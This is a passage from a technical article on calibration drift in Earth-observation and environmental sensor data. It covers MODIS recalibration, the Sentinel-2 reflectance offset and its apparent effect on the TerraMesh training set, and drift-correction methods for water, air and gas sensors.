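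The choice of desert matters, though. Lyapustin and colleagues examined seven recommended sites and kept four. They rejected one in Niger because its seasonal swings were too strong, and one each in Sudan and Mali because their trends were much larger and in opposite directions. The four they kept agreed with one another only to within a factor of two or three. Dropping sites that disagree is defensible when there is a physical reason, such as moving dunes or nearby dust, but the paper gives none for Sudan and Mali. If the remaining deserts are brightening slightly, the correction removes that brightening and wrongly darkens every forest in the archive.

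Deserts are also bright, so they test the instrument at only one end of its range. If a desert with a reflectance of 0.25 reads 0.005 too low, the cause could be a 2% loss of gain or an offset of −0.005. For a forest with a red reflectance of 0.05, the right correction would be 0.001 if the cause is gain loss and 0.005 if it is an offset. A view of dark space, where the true value is practically zero, provides the low-end reference, as the cold bath does in the thermometer example.

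The Moon is a steadier target than any desert because it has no weather or atmosphere. Terra has to roll to see it, which it does about nine times a year, and then sees it at only one mirror angle. For Collection 6, the calibration team therefore used deserts to find how the sensor's response varies with angle and the Moon to set the level of that response. This is less accurate than viewing the Moon directly at every angle would be.

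To correct for polarisation, the ocean specialists used Aqua as the reference. They used Aqua's measurements of the open ocean and the haze above it, plus wind speed, to calculate the light Terra should have received at its own time and viewing angle. The ratio of measured to calculated light gave a monthly correction. The ocean is too dark at longer wavelengths for this to work well, so Lyapustin and colleagues applied the correction only to the shortest bands. They then adjusted both instruments using the deserts, scaled Terra to match Aqua, and tested the result on a 500-kilometre square of the state of Georgia, where the vegetation trends from the two instruments became practically indistinguishable. They say this validates the procedure. The test does show that a correction derived from sand carries over to vegetation, but it can't detect an error in Aqua because Terra had already been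 scaled to match it.

Ground stations are the most independent check, but on the Greenland ice sheet, automatic weather stations ice over and tilt as the ice moves. Casey and colleagues cite a comparison in which Terra's Collection 6 snow brightness agreed with most stations to within 0.04. A comparison this coarse can help find large errors, but 0.04 is four times the 0.01 per decade that they consider the smallest trend MODIS can reliably detect.

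*Characterization of Terra and Aqua MODIS VIS, NIR, and SWIR Spectral Bands' Calibration Stability* compared four ways of tracking the two instruments' calibration and found that the methods agreed to within 2%, with an uncertainty below 1.5% for most bands. Agreement to within 2% is good enough to map forests but not to study an index that changes by 0.2% a year, because the real change would take a decade to equal the disagreement.

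The most recent data are the least certain, because a new drift has to continue for some time before it stands out against a desert's natural variation. Casey and colleagues found that the gap between Terra and Aqua had been growing again since 2014, even in Collection 6, and advise trusting Aqua when the two disagree for reasons other than the time of day. A model trained on the corrected archive therefore gets its worst-calibrated inputs when it is run on this month's images.

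### Taking the standard into orbit

All of these methods track how an instrument has changed since launch. A more direct solution is to fly an instrument whose measurements remain traceable to SI units in orbit, and compare other satellites with it when both view the same place at nearly the same time.

CLARREO Pathfinder launched on 15 May 2026, and NASA mounted it on the outside of the International Space Station a week later, according to NASA's *CLARREO Pathfinder* (2026). It took its first measurements over western Canada, in more than 600 wavelength bands. When NASA announced them that summer, the mission was in its first phase of commissioning and had several months of tests left, so no satellite record has been recalibrated against it yet.

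The instrument measures the Sun through an opening 0.5 millimetres wide and the Earth through one 20 millimetres wide, which collects 1,600 times as much light. Reflectance is the ratio of the two measurements, so a loss of detector sensitivity cancels as long as both are made before the sensitivity changes again. The NASA description of the method lists further checks for errors that don't cancel. The instrument scans the Sun through both openings to find uneven response, measures a mercury-argon lamp to check its wavelength scale, and measures dark space. A separate team will also predict the instrument's readings from laboratory measurements made before launch, with an expected uncertainty of 0.5%.

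The target is a standard uncertainty of 0.3% to 0.6%, according to NASA. If two instruments flown decades apart each had an independent uncertainty of 0.5%, the difference between their records would be uncertain by 0.7%, compared with 2.8% if each had an uncertainty of 2%. The lower uncertainty would let scientists compare two periods even if no satellite had covered the years between them.

CLARREO Pathfinder can calibrate instruments that are working now, but Terra's drift in 2007 is still known only from observations of deserts and the Moon and from comparisons with Aqua. The Space Station's orbit also stays within about 52 degrees of the equator, so it never passes over Greenland, and any correction for the ice sheet has to come from comparisons made elsewhere.

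A second mission of this kind will probably not fly. The European Space Agency (ESA) was building TRUTHS for the United Kingdom as a "standards laboratory in space" that would measure both sunlight and the light the Earth reflects. The UK withdrew its funding at the end of 2025, which led to the mission's suspension, according to an updated version of ESA's *A benchmark for climate data* (2021). A World Meteorological Organization satellite database entry from February 2026 lists the mission as cancelled. Part of the money went to other Earth-observation work, according to Spatial Source's *UK commits an extra £120m for Earth observation*.

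### When the orbit drifts

A satellite's data can also shift because its orbit changes, even if the instrument works perfectly. Terra and Aqua were launched into orbits that cross the equator at the same local time every day, so the Sun is equally high in images from the same date in different years. Keeping to that schedule takes fuel, and NASA stopped the manoeuvres that maintained it for Terra in 2020 and for Aqua in 2021. Terra now crosses earlier than its original time of about 10:30 a.m., and Aqua crosses later than its original time of about 1:30 p.m.

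At the equator on an equinox, the Sun is 22.5° from overhead at 10:30, and a 20-metre tree casts a shadow of about 8 metres. At 9:00 the Sun is 45° from overhead and the shadow is 20 metres long. The satellite therefore records a darker forest at 9:00, even though the trees and the gain have not changed. The measurand has changed, because a surface's reflectance depends on the direction of the light. A model trained on images from the years when the crossing time was fixed then receives images from an hour absent from its training data.

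The usual correction estimates how a surface's reflectance varies with the angles of the Sun and the satellite, then converts each reading to a standard geometry. Lyapustin and colleagues did this for the deserts they studied, using a standard Sun angle of 45°, and still found a seasonal variation in reflectance of 0.015 to 0.02. Forests are harder to model than deserts because their shade is deep and changing.

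Weather satellites launched before MODIS also drifted. *Quantification of Impact of Orbital Drift on Inter-Annual Trends in AVHRR NDVI Data* used Aqua's MODIS as the reference for studying how that affected their vegetation trends. Aqua was a sensible choice while its overpass time was stable, but its recent data need a reference too. Comparisons between Terra and Aqua have also become harder to interpret, because their overpass times are moving towards opposite ends of the day and their readings should now diverge even if both calibrations are perfect. The gap that Casey and colleagues noticed opened in 2014, well before the manoeuvres stopped, so orbital drift can't explain how it began.

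Another recalibration is on the way. The menu on the *Publications* page of NASA's MODIS calibration team already lists Collection 7 beside Collections 6 and 6.1. A new version can itself shift the measurements a trained model receives. The change from Collection 5 to 6 lowered Terra's average global EVI by about 1.5%, more than five years' worth of the greening seen in Collection 6.

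## Putting archived satellite data on one scale

The values in the MODIS archive changed when NASA recalibrated it to correct for aging instruments. Archived values can also change while an instrument works perfectly, if the agency changes how its software encodes them. ESA did this in January 2022 with Sentinel-2, whose satellites photograph the world's land every five days in 13 wavelength bands. ESA announced the change in advance, but one of the largest training sets in Earth observation still seems to contain images on two scales.

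### How the files store reflectance

A Sentinel-2 file stores whole numbers. Until the change, each number was the reflectance multiplied by 10,000, so a reflectance of 0.04 became 400. Zero meant the pixel had no data.

That format could not store negative reflectance values. No real surface has a negative reflectance, but the correction for scattered light can produce one over a dark lake by subtracting slightly too much. Raising negative values to zero makes averages too high. If a lake has a reflectance of 0.002 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005, the average over many pixels comes out at 0.0032, which is more than 50% too high.

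ESA's solution was to add 1000 to every stored value, which leaves room for reflectances down to −0.1. It came with a software release, Processing Baseline 04.00, which ESA's *Sentinel 2 L2A Data Quality Report* (2022) dates to 25 January 2022. The conversion is now different for older and newer files:

reflectance = stored value / 10,000 (before baseline 04.00)

reflectance = (stored value − 1000) / 10,000 (baseline 04.00 and later)

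The change affects both products ESA distributes, Level-1C (reflectance at the top of the atmosphere) and Level-2A (surface reflectance after atmospheric correction). Copernicus Australasia's *Sentinel-2 product upgrade* warned of a high risk to existing processing software.

For example, a new file stores a field's red reflectance of 0.04 as 1400 and its near-infrared reflectance of 0.30 as 4000. The vegetation index (NDVI) then depends on whether and how the user converts the stored values back to reflectance.

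| Treatment of the stored values | Red | Near-infrared | NDVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1000 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Ignore the offset | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Subtract 1000 twice | −0.06 | 0.20 | 1.86 |
| Subtract 1000 twice, then raise negative values to zero | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Add 1000 by mistake | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

An offset common to both bands cancels in their difference but not in their sum, and the index divides by the sum. It is easy to apply the offset with the wrong sign because the metadata gives it as −1000, and the general formula in the Disasters Charter's *sentinel 2* adds it. Subtracting −1000 raises every pixel by another 1000.

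Ignoring the offset makes the field's index drop by 0.28 overnight, compared with the 0.001 to 0.004 a year lost to the fading of Terra's blue band. Subtracting the offset twice gives an impossible 1.86, which any range check would catch, but if negative reflectances are set to zero, the result is 1.00, which passes. Ignoring the offset is also harder to notice over bright ground. A desert with reflectances of 0.35 and 0.45 has an index of 0.125, and the mistake only lowers it to 0.10.

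Checking whether reflectances fall in the expected range can even lead users to choose the wrong conversion. In *Get Sentinel-2 Reflectance values from DN for mosaicking*, the user eoasker was combining images from 2018 to 2023 and found that the official formula sometimes gave negative reflectances, while skipping the offset usually gave values between 0 and 1. The new format was designed to keep those negative values.

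### The TerraMesh images

TerraMesh is a public collection of more than nine million samples, each aligning Sentinel-2 images with radar, elevation and land-cover maps of the same place. It is best known as the training data for TerraMind, a general-purpose model from IBM, ESA and the research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich that other teams adapt to tasks such as mapping floods. According to *TerraMind* (2025), every version of the model was trained on all or part of TerraMesh.

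*TerraMesh* (Blumenstiel, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2025) merges two earlier collections, MajorTOM-Core and SSL4EO-S12, whose Sentinel-2 images came from different providers. One version of the paper describes adding 1000 to images from before 2022, which gives a typical range of 1000 to 11,000. An updated version describes subtracting 1000 from later images, which gives 0 to 10,000. Either method would put all the images on one scale, but users need to know which one applies. The code in the supplement computes NDVI by subtracting 1000 from both bands and setting negative values to zero, which is correct only under the first description. On an image without the offset, it would give the example field an NDVI of 1.00.

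Nils Lehmann, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, noticed regular fluctuations in one of his models' training loss and disappointing results on another Sentinel-2 data set. In *Investigating a Hidden Data Inconsistency in TerraMesh*, he compared images from before and after the change and found that the band means were 722 to 966 units lower in the later images. He took this as confirmation that nobody had harmonised the two groups.

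### Working out which images are wrong

The sign of the difference doesn't fit that explanation. ESA's change raised the stored values, so an offset left in the later images would make them higher by about 1000, not lower. Lehmann describes the change as a shift of −1000, but that is the number in the metadata, not the change in the stored values.

Two other mistakes would make values lower in the later images than in the earlier ones. Someone may have subtracted the offset twice from the later images, or some of the earlier images may carry an extra 1000. The rest of the evidence points to the earlier images, although a double subtraction is the more obvious guess.

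Pixels without data are stored as 0, so subtracting the offset once turns them into −1000 and subtracting it twice turns them into −2000. Lehmann found a spike at about −1000 in the later images, which suggests that the offset was correctly subtracted once.

Lehmann presents the figures in his table as surface reflectance, but they seem to be top-of-atmosphere reflectance. For the first band, he gives a mean of 2723 for images from before the change and 1757 for images from after it, so the mean of the whole collection should lie between the two. IBM's *terramesh.py* (2025), the code that loads the collection, lists a surface mean of 1390, which is below both, and a top-of-atmosphere mean of 2357, which is between them. If 61% of the images are from before the change, the weighted average of Lehmann's two means is within 2% of the published top-of-atmosphere mean in all twelve rows.

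Top-of-atmosphere files include the cirrus band, which surface files leave out, and it falls in the row Lehmann labels B11. Water vapour absorbs almost all the light at this wavelength before it reaches the ground and returns, so the band records little except high cloud and should average close to zero. The later images have a mean of 38 in this row, so each explanation predicts a different pair of values.

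| Explanation | Cirrus mean, earlier images | Cirrus mean, later images |
|---|---|---|
| Offset left in the later images | about 40 | about 1040 |
| Offset subtracted twice from the later images | about 40 | about −960 |
| Extra 1000 in three quarters of the earlier images | about 790 | about 40 |
| Lehmann's table | 792 | 38 |

The standard deviation also agrees. If 75.4% of the earlier images have an extra 1000 and the rest do not, and cirrus varies as it does in the later images, the earlier values should have a standard deviation of 443. Lehmann's table gives 442.8. The other bands differ by up to 966 rather than 754. A pure offset would be the same in every band, so the earlier images probably also show brighter or cloudier scenes.

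This is an inference from summary figures, and confirming it would require the processing history of the original files. The figures also don't show how the extra 1000 got there. The team may have applied the procedure described in the earlier version of the paper to part of the collection, or they may have removed the offset from images taken after January 2022 and missed older images that ESA had since reprocessed with the new software. Lehmann set out to check the surface images, but his table doesn't show whether they have the same fault.

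Lehmann proposes adding 1000 to every image taken on or after 24 January 2022, limiting the values to between 0 and 10,000, and recomputing the statistics. If the extra 1000 is in the earlier images, his fix would put about 85% of the top-of-atmosphere images on a scale that is 1000 too high and leave the other 15% off that scale. Subtracting 1000 from the affected images would be better. The cirrus band can identify them one by one, because its darkest pixels will be near 1000 in affected images and near 0 in the rest. This band serves the same purpose as the view of dark space that MODIS uses.

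### Whether it harmed TerraMind

Lehmann hypothesized that the inconsistency could make TerraMind perform worse on consistently processed images, but he did not test this on the model. In benchmarks by Blumenstiel and colleagues, TerraMind's average score for overlap with the true maps was 66.6 out of 100 across six tasks, against 63.6 for the best competing model. Those scores can't show how the inconsistency affected performance, because that would require comparing TerraMind with a copy trained on corrected images.

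Blumenstiel and colleagues trained a second model on only the SSL4EO-S12 locations, with the same amount of computing. It beat the full model on two tasks, mapping burn scars in the United States and crops in France. They suggest this is because SSL4EO-S12 covers both countries well. All the Sentinel-2 images in SSL4EO-S12 also came from one provider, so a more consistent scale could have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

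The only measured test of a correction used a different model. In *EO-VAE*, Lehmann, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress and reconstruct satellite images, once on part of TerraMesh as published and once on a version with harmonised surface images. They report that the correction made no statistically significant difference. With the correction, their score for reconstruction quality fell from 42.80 to 37.58 decibels, but the score rose from 21.60 to 22.17 when they used the compressor to sharpen images from another data set.

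The fall in reconstruction quality is weak evidence against the correction. The score for radar images also fell, from 37.23 to 35.22, although the correction doesn't change radar data, so the two training runs must have differed for other reasons. Reconstruction is also a poor test of the harm from mixing scales, because a network that sees both scales in training can learn to reproduce both. The sharpening test is more relevant because it uses outside images, but a gain of 0.57 decibels from one pair of models is too small to show whether the correction helps.

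In June 2026, the download page for IBM and ESA's *TerraMind 1.0 base* model had no warning about the offset. The TerraMesh team does not seem to have replied publicly or released a corrected version.

The making of TerraMesh provides better evidence that changes in processing can harm models. Blumenstiel and colleagues tried to create extra labels with two existing models, one for land cover and one for tree height, both trained on Sentinel-2 images from 2019 and 2020. The models predicted snow in deserts and negative tree heights. Reflectances in the original training images differed widely from those in versions processed with newer software, and applying a fixed offset or scaling factor did not reduce the errors. ESA had also changed the geometric and radiometric processing in 2021, so correcting for the offset of 1000 alone may not make old and new images equivalent. Blumenstiel and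 colleagues also mention atmospheric differences between years as a possible cause. A cloud-detection model trained on a mixture of data sets worked well on images from every year.

### Finding out which scale an image is on

The first step is to check each file's processing baseline, as eoasker was advised to do. The date the satellite took the image isn't enough, because ESA has reprocessed older scenes with newer software under the name Collection-1, so a scene from 2019 can carry the offset. The baseline is in the file name, where N0400 means 04.00.

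Rules based on the date are common, but they use different dates. Lehmann's fix begins on 24 January 2022. A function for Microsoft's archive, in *baseline change.ipynb*, begins on 25 January, so the two treat an image from 24 January differently. The Disasters Charter's guide dates the upgrade to 29 September 2021. TerraMesh's loader supplies the time of each image but not its baseline, so users have to go back to the original files or infer the scale from the pixels.

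The baseline shows what ESA did, but the provider may have changed the values since.

| Source of the images | Scale of images with baseline 04.00 or later |
|---|---|
| ESA's own files, and Sentinel Hub's copy on Amazon's cloud | New, with the offset |
| Google Earth Engine, ordinary collections | New, with the offset |
| Google Earth Engine, collections labelled "harmonized" | Old |
| Sentinel Hub's own service, with harmonizeValues switched on | Old, with negative values raised to zero |
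| Element 84's collection | Old for scenes marked as already corrected |

Google describes its harmonised collection as shifting newer images into the range of older ones. According to the answer in *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and harmonizeValues*, Amazon's copy reproduces ESA's values unchanged, and the harmonising option doesn't apply to it. In *Harmonization status for L1C and L2A on AWS*, a user found blue values below 1000 in an image from October 2022 and suspected that someone had already subtracted the offset. Since Amazon's copy keeps ESA's values, these were probably negative reflectances.

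Software can repeat a correction that the provider has already made. In *Offset applying on Element84 products*, a user noticed that a program's new code seemed to subtract the offset from every scene, including one from 1 August 2022 that Element 84 had already corrected. The program's earlier code checked the processing baseline, but that check would also fail here, because removing the offset doesn't change the baseline. A data set needs separate fields for the processing version and the correction applied, as in the metadata list for sensors.

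Sentinel Hub raises negative values to zero, according to *Sentinel-2 processing baseline 4 changes*. This brings back the bias over dark lakes, and because zero also means no data, a program that skips missing pixels will skip the darkest water too. A user in *Clamp negative reflectance to 0 (NODATA) for Baseline 04.00* considered a minimum of 1 instead, which would keep the pixels but lose the negative values. Storing signed numbers with a separate mask for missing pixels keeps both.

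The auditor then checks the pixels themselves. For each combination of provider and baseline, the auditor plots the darkest 1% of each image against its date, leaving out pixels without data. Water and deep shadow should be close to 0 on the old scale and close to 1000 on the new one, so a jump on one date or two separate bands of points means that the scales are mixed. The darkest 1% is safer than the minimum because a single bad pixel can set the minimum. In a histogram of each group, a spike at −1000 suggests that 1000 was subtracted from missing pixels.

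Normalisation statistics are computed last, because recomputing them on mixed data doesn't remove the offset between scales. Suppose half the images have a mean of 1500 and the other half show the same ground with a mean of 2500, both with a standard deviation of 1000. The pooled mean is 2000 and the pooled standard deviation is 1118, so after normalisation the same ground averages −0.45 in one half and +0.45 in the other. Normalising each half separately would remove the offset, but it would also remove any real difference between the periods, such as more cloud.

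When inputs are normalized with TerraMesh's published statistics, an uncorrected offset of 1000 shifts a model's input by 0.6 standard deviations in the first top-of-atmosphere band and by almost 2 in the cirrus band. A user also has to match the statistics to the model. CyberGIS's *TerraMind (terramind)* warns that two versions of TerraMind use different statistics, so changing the version silently changes the input. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026) points out that overlapping image tiles can also bias the statistics by counting the same pixels more than once.

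### Radar images from different providers

Provider differences are harder to correct in data from Sentinel-1, the radar counterpart of Sentinel-2. It sends out microwave pulses and measures how strongly the ground reflects them, usually in decibels. ESA's most widely used Sentinel-1 product needs further processing before anyone can compare images, and Sialelli and colleagues note that providers differ in three parts of that processing.

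Data providers differ in their backscatter convention, the area by which the software divides the returned signal. Some use the area on the ground, and others use the area at right angles to the beam. Over flat ground, the second convention gives a value higher by a factor of 1 / cos(angle), where the angle is measured between the beam and the vertical. The difference is 0.6 decibels at 30° and 1.5 decibels at 45°, roughly the angles at the two sides of a Sentinel-1 image, so subtracting a constant leaves a gradient of 0.9 decibels across the image.

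Providers also use different elevation models, the maps of terrain height that software needs to correct for slopes. A hillside facing the satellite looks brighter than flat ground with the same vegetation, and an error in the mapped slope leaves some of that extra brightness in the data. The leftover brightness is small on plains but can be large in mountains.

Speckle is the grainy noise that makes neighbouring radar pixels differ even over a uniform field. Some providers smooth it out, while others leave that to the user. Like the one-input model that was moved to a noisier instrument, a model trained on smoothed images and run on grainy ones has a slope that is too steep for its new readings.

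TerraMesh contains radar images from two providers. Its SSL4EO-S12 samples use Google Earth Engine images that are not fully corrected for terrain, while its MajorTOM-Core samples use terrain-corrected images from Microsoft's Planetary Computer. The published means differ by 1.6 decibels in one polarisation and 2.9 in the other, but the difference reflects geography as well as processing, since SSL4EO-S12 concentrates on cities. TerraMind receives the two products as separate inputs, so it doesn't have to treat them as the same measurement. However, it has seen the Earth Engine images mostly around cities, so an Earth Engine image of a remote forest is unlike most of those it was trained on.

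Sialelli and colleagues advise choosing a provider at the start of a project, because a model trained on one provider's images and run on another's can produce a map that looks plausible but is wrong, with no warning. Projects can easily end up switching providers, since the one that is convenient for training is often not the cheapest for mapping a continent. The WorldCereal team produced its 2021 global crop maps entirely on Amazon's cloud and then moved to the European archive for the next phase.

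Before switching data providers, a team can download a few dozen of the same scenes from both and subtract one version from the other pixel by pixel. A constant difference means an offset. In radar images, a difference that grows across the image suggests a different backscatter convention, one that follows the hills suggests a different elevation model, and a fine-grained one suggests a different treatment of speckle. The comparison has to include scenes from several processing baselines, because the providers' recent images can match while their older ones differ if only one provider has replaced them.

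## Correcting drift in data already collected

Subtracting ESA's offset from a Sentinel-2 image is simple because ESA published the number. Nobody publishes such a number for an ageing sensor, so anyone correcting its old readings has to estimate how far it had drifted when each one was taken. Some methods need regular checks against a standard, others need a few known samples, and one needs only an older set of readings to compare with the new ones. Methods that use less outside evidence depend more on assumptions, and mistakes in those assumptions are harder to notice.

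### Interpolating between two checks

Suppose an operator checks a river thermometer in January and finds no error, then checks it a year later and finds that it reads 0.6 °C high. The usual correction assumes that the error grew in a straight line:

error at time t = (1 − λ) × error at the first check + λ × error at the second check

Here λ is the fraction of the interval that has passed. After three months λ is 0.25 and the estimated error is 0.15 °C, so a reading of 12.40 °C becomes 12.25 °C. If each check covers two temperatures, the operator can interpolate the gain and offset separately. The aged thermometer's gain rose from 1.00 to 1.02 and its offset from 0 to 0.3 °C over three years. After one year the estimates are 1.0067 and 0.1 °C, so a reading of 20.50 °C becomes 20.26 °C.

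Hodson and Schwarz add an uncertainty by treating the error as a steady trend plus random wandering. Between two exact checks the straight line is still the best estimate, and its variance is

σ² × a × b / (a + b)

where a is the time since the first check, b is the time until the second, and σ² is the variance that the wandering adds per unit of time. If σ² is 0.01 °C² per month, the correction has a standard uncertainty of 0.17 °C in the middle of the year and almost none next to a check. Without the second check, the uncertainty would keep growing, to 0.24 °C after six months and 0.35 °C after twelve.

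Real checks are noisy, which matters most when they are frequent. With weekly visits, straight lines drawn from each check to the next mostly follow the noise. Hodson and Schwarz use a Kalman smoother, which weighs each check against a prediction based on the earlier ones. If the prediction is 0.10 ± 0.05 °C and the check gives 0.20 ± 0.05 °C, the estimate is 0.15 ± 0.035 °C. The smoother then works backwards through the record so that later checks also improve the earlier estimates.

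A new sensor has had too few checks to show how fast it drifts, so the method also uses data from similar sensors in the network. It estimates the drift rate by averaging the sensor's own rate with the network's, weighted by the years of evidence for each. For example, if the network drifts by 0.1 °C a year on average and that average counts as two years of evidence, a new sensor that seems to drift at 0.5 °C a year over its first six months gets an estimate of (2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.18 °C a year. If the sensor still shows a rate of 0.5 °C a year after eight years, the estimate rises to 0.42 °C a year.

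Hodson and Schwarz tried this on the US Geological Survey's water thermometers, with 1,357 sensors for calibration drift and 2,632 for fouling. Their 95% intervals for the next check contained 94% of the drift checks and 96% of the fouling checks. This coverage is good, but the model's parameters came from the same checks. Regular visits are necessary because knowing a sensor's average drift rate is little help. A sensor with the median fitted values would drift steadily by only 0.015 °C in a year but wander by about 0.19 °C.

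Interpolation's main weakness is that it handles sudden changes badly. If the river thermometer was accurate until a storm buried it in mud in September, interpolation would still subtract 0.3 °C from accurate readings in June. The prediction errors in the Survey's data had far more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, especially for fouling, so Hodson and Schwarz suggest a distribution with heavier tails. That makes the intervals more realistic, but two checks aren't enough to date the storm. A referee for Hodson and Schwarz also questioned whether a linear trend is enough and asked for a discussion of the method's pitfalls.

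### Modelling the gain and offset as curves

When there are more than two calibrations, a curve can be fitted to all of them. *Not All Those Who Drift Are Lost* (Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues, 2025) uses Gaussian process regression to fit one curve to a sensor's offset and another to its gain. This method assumes that values close together in time are similar, and a formula called a kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades. Each point on a curve is a weighted combination of the calibrations, with less weight on the uncertain ones. The curve's stated uncertainty grows with distance in time from the calibrations. The corrected value is (reading − offset at that time) / gain at that time.

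They tested it on four dissolved-oxygen sensors in a water tank for 17 days. The tank alternated between three hours of compressed air and two hours of nitrogen, so the oxygen level moved between saturation and zero. Each calibration used three to six readings near each extreme, paired with readings from an optical reference sensor. The table gives the change in mean squared error compared with keeping the last calibration until the next one, averaged over calibration intervals of 10 to 100 hours.

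| Sensor | Straight line between calibrations | Gaussian process | Gaussian process, past calibrations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −31% | −91% | −30% |
| 2 | −19% | −17% | −2% |
| 3 | −15% | −24% | +1% |
| 4 | −19% | −27% | −2% |

The paper's headline reduction in squared error, up to 90%, comes from sensor 1, which drifted badly. For the other three sensors, the average reduction was about 23%, compared with 18% for a straight-line fit. A 23% reduction in squared error means the typical error fell by only about 12%.

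The last column matters to anyone running a model on live data, because a live correction can use only past calibrations. With that limit, three of the four sensors gained almost nothing from correction.

A poorly chosen kernel can also produce very large errors. With calibrations every ten hours, a kernel that assumes very smooth curves gave sensor 1 an error more than 500 times that of reusing the last calibration. The likely cause is that the correction divides by the gain, which produces enormous values if the fitted curve comes close to zero. Setting a minimum gain would be a sensible precaution. The test also used the optical sensor for both calibration and scoring, so it couldn't detect an error in the optical sensor itself.

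### Calibrating the least certain sensor first

Operators can also use the curves' uncertainties to decide where to send a technician. Hurst and colleagues give every sensor a minimum calibration rate and share the rest of the budget in proportion to each sensor's current uncertainty. Suppose four sensors have a total budget of 0.1 calibrations an hour, an average of one per sensor every 40 hours, and no sensor may go longer than 100 hours without one. The minimum rate is then 0.01 an hour per sensor, which leaves 0.06 to share. If sensor 1 has half of the total uncertainty and the others have a sixth each, sensor 1 gets a calibration every 25 hours and the others every 50.

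The algorithm updates the calibration rates every hour and blends each new rate with the old one to avoid abrupt changes in the schedule. Averaged over all budgets, it lowered the mean squared error by 11.4% compared with a fixed schedule. The reduction was 15.7% when excluding the largest budget, one calibration per ten hours, at which the adaptive schedule was 10% worse than the fixed one because of the noisy sensor 2.

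Unlike the staircase method, which reacts to the last error found, this schedule depends on the model's uncertainty. That uncertainty does not reflect a sudden sensor failure until the next calibration, so the 100-hour limit in the example is essential.

### Low-cost air sensors beside a reference station

For air pollution sensors, the outside evidence for correcting drift usually comes from an official monitoring station. The owner puts a cheap sensor beside the station for some weeks, fits a model that predicts the station's readings from the sensor's voltages and the temperature and humidity, and then moves the sensor to the place of interest. The corrected readings at the new site depend on the relation learned at the station.

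In *Evaluating and improving the reliability of gas-phase sensor system calibrations*, Vikram, Collier-Oxandale and colleagues (2019) tested how accurate calibrations are after sensors move to a new site. They rotated nine sensor packages through three Californian stations, at El Cajon and Donovan near San Diego and at Shafter near Bakersfield. The table shows the average nitrogen dioxide error, in parts per billion (ppb), of models trained at El Cajon. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

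| Model | El Cajon | Donovan | Shafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 3.9 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Neural network, two layers | 2.1 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Neural network, four layers | 1.5 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Random forest | 0.97 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

The random forest's error rose about sixfold. Nitrogen dioxide at Donovan averaged about 10 ppb, so an error of 5.8 ppb is more than half the average concentration. Linear regression was less accurate everywhere, but its error only doubled. Vikram and colleagues recommend it to users who need to know in advance how large their errors will be.

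They attribute the failure to overfitting. At any one station, pollution rises and falls with the weather and the time of day, and a flexible model can use those patterns in place of the gas signal. Suppose ozone at the first station is always about 50 ppb when the air is 30 °C. A model that has learned this will predict 50 ppb on a 30 °C afternoon somewhere else, even if the true value is 30 ppb. Some of the largest errors at Shafter occurred at humidity levels that the training data covered, so the failure was not simply due to weather missing from that data.

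However, the sixfold increase probably overstates the effect of moving. Vikram and colleagues tested at El Cajon on minutes chosen at random from the same weeks as the training data, so nearly every test minute had training minutes on either side of it. The nitrogen dioxide sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 7.5 ppb, which makes an average error of 0.97 ppb hard to explain from the gas signal alone. The season also changed along with the place, because a package couldn't be at two stations at once.

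Part of the added error was a constant bias, which a few reference readings at the new site could remove. Better algorithms helped only modestly. A network that Vikram and colleagues trained, with a small correction for each sensor and a large part shared by all of them, reduced the error by up to 11% for nitrogen dioxide and 6% to 13% for ozone compared with the random forest. Training on data from all three stations worked much better, but only because that data included the test station.

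Later results are mixed. *In-field Calibration of Low-Cost Sensors through XGBoost & Aggregate Sensor Data* (2025) pooled data from many particle sensors and reported a root-mean-square error of 6.41 for new sensors within the training area and, after a small amount of extra training on local data, 6.52 outside it. *Geographically Weighted Regression for Air Quality Low-Cost Sensor Calibration* (2025) corrected sensors that had no reference beside them by giving more weight to nearby stations. Its two worst sensors were in industrial surroundings very unlike those of the stations, and about 8% of their corrected readings were negative, which is impossible for a concentration.

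The newest benchmark, *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, measures the effects of location and sensor ageing separately. Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026) recorded paired readings from cheap and better sensors at five places in one university laboratory for six months. They trained on the first half of the data and tested on the last 40%, divided into four periods. Between the first and last periods, their best model's error rose by 24.6% for carbon monoxide and 57.2% for fine particles. Removing a location's cheap-sensor readings from the training data raised the carbon monoxide error by 61.2% but the particle error by only 1.3%.

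The "reference" sensors in that study are themselves inexpensive. The one for carbon monoxide is another metal-oxide device, so some of the growing error could be drift in the reference. The record runs from January to July, so the change of season could also account for some of the error.

Regularly returning sensors to the reference station limits both problems. In *Recalibration of low-cost O3 and PM2.5 sensors*, Gäbel and Hertig (2026) swapped sensors between the reference station and the measurement site every month, so one was always being calibrated while the other measured. Each month of field readings then falls between two calibrations, and the owner can interpolate between them. A referee called the strategy useful but objected that it doesn't establish how often sensors need recalibration.

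### Reusing an old model with a few known samples

A laboratory that can mix its own gases can recalibrate sensors without a monitoring station. Schauer, Morsch and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Calibration Transfer and Drift Compensation for MOS Gas Sensors*, calibrated seven metal-oxide sensors at Saarland University with 200 gas mixtures, ran them in the field for a year, and calibrated them again. The two calibrations show how the sensors aged, and the data also show differences between batches, because three sensors came from one production batch and four from another.

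Schauer and colleagues' model reduces each sensor's signal to 1,152 numbers, the averages and slopes over one-second segments, then selects the useful ones and combines them in a linear regression. They rewrote the fitted model as a neural network that gives the same predictions. They froze the part that computes and scales the numbers and retrained only the selection and the regression, using as few as 20 new mixtures. The table shows the resulting errors for acetone, in ppb.

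| Change | Old model | Old model retrained on 20 mixtures | New model trained on the same 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year in the field, batch 1 | 266.9 | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| A year in the field, batch 2 | 300.1 | about 21 | 23.3 |
| Batch 1 to batch 2, before the field | 70.5 | 21.2 | 42.3 |
| Batch 1 to batch 2, after the field | 73.7 | 18.9 | 23.2 |

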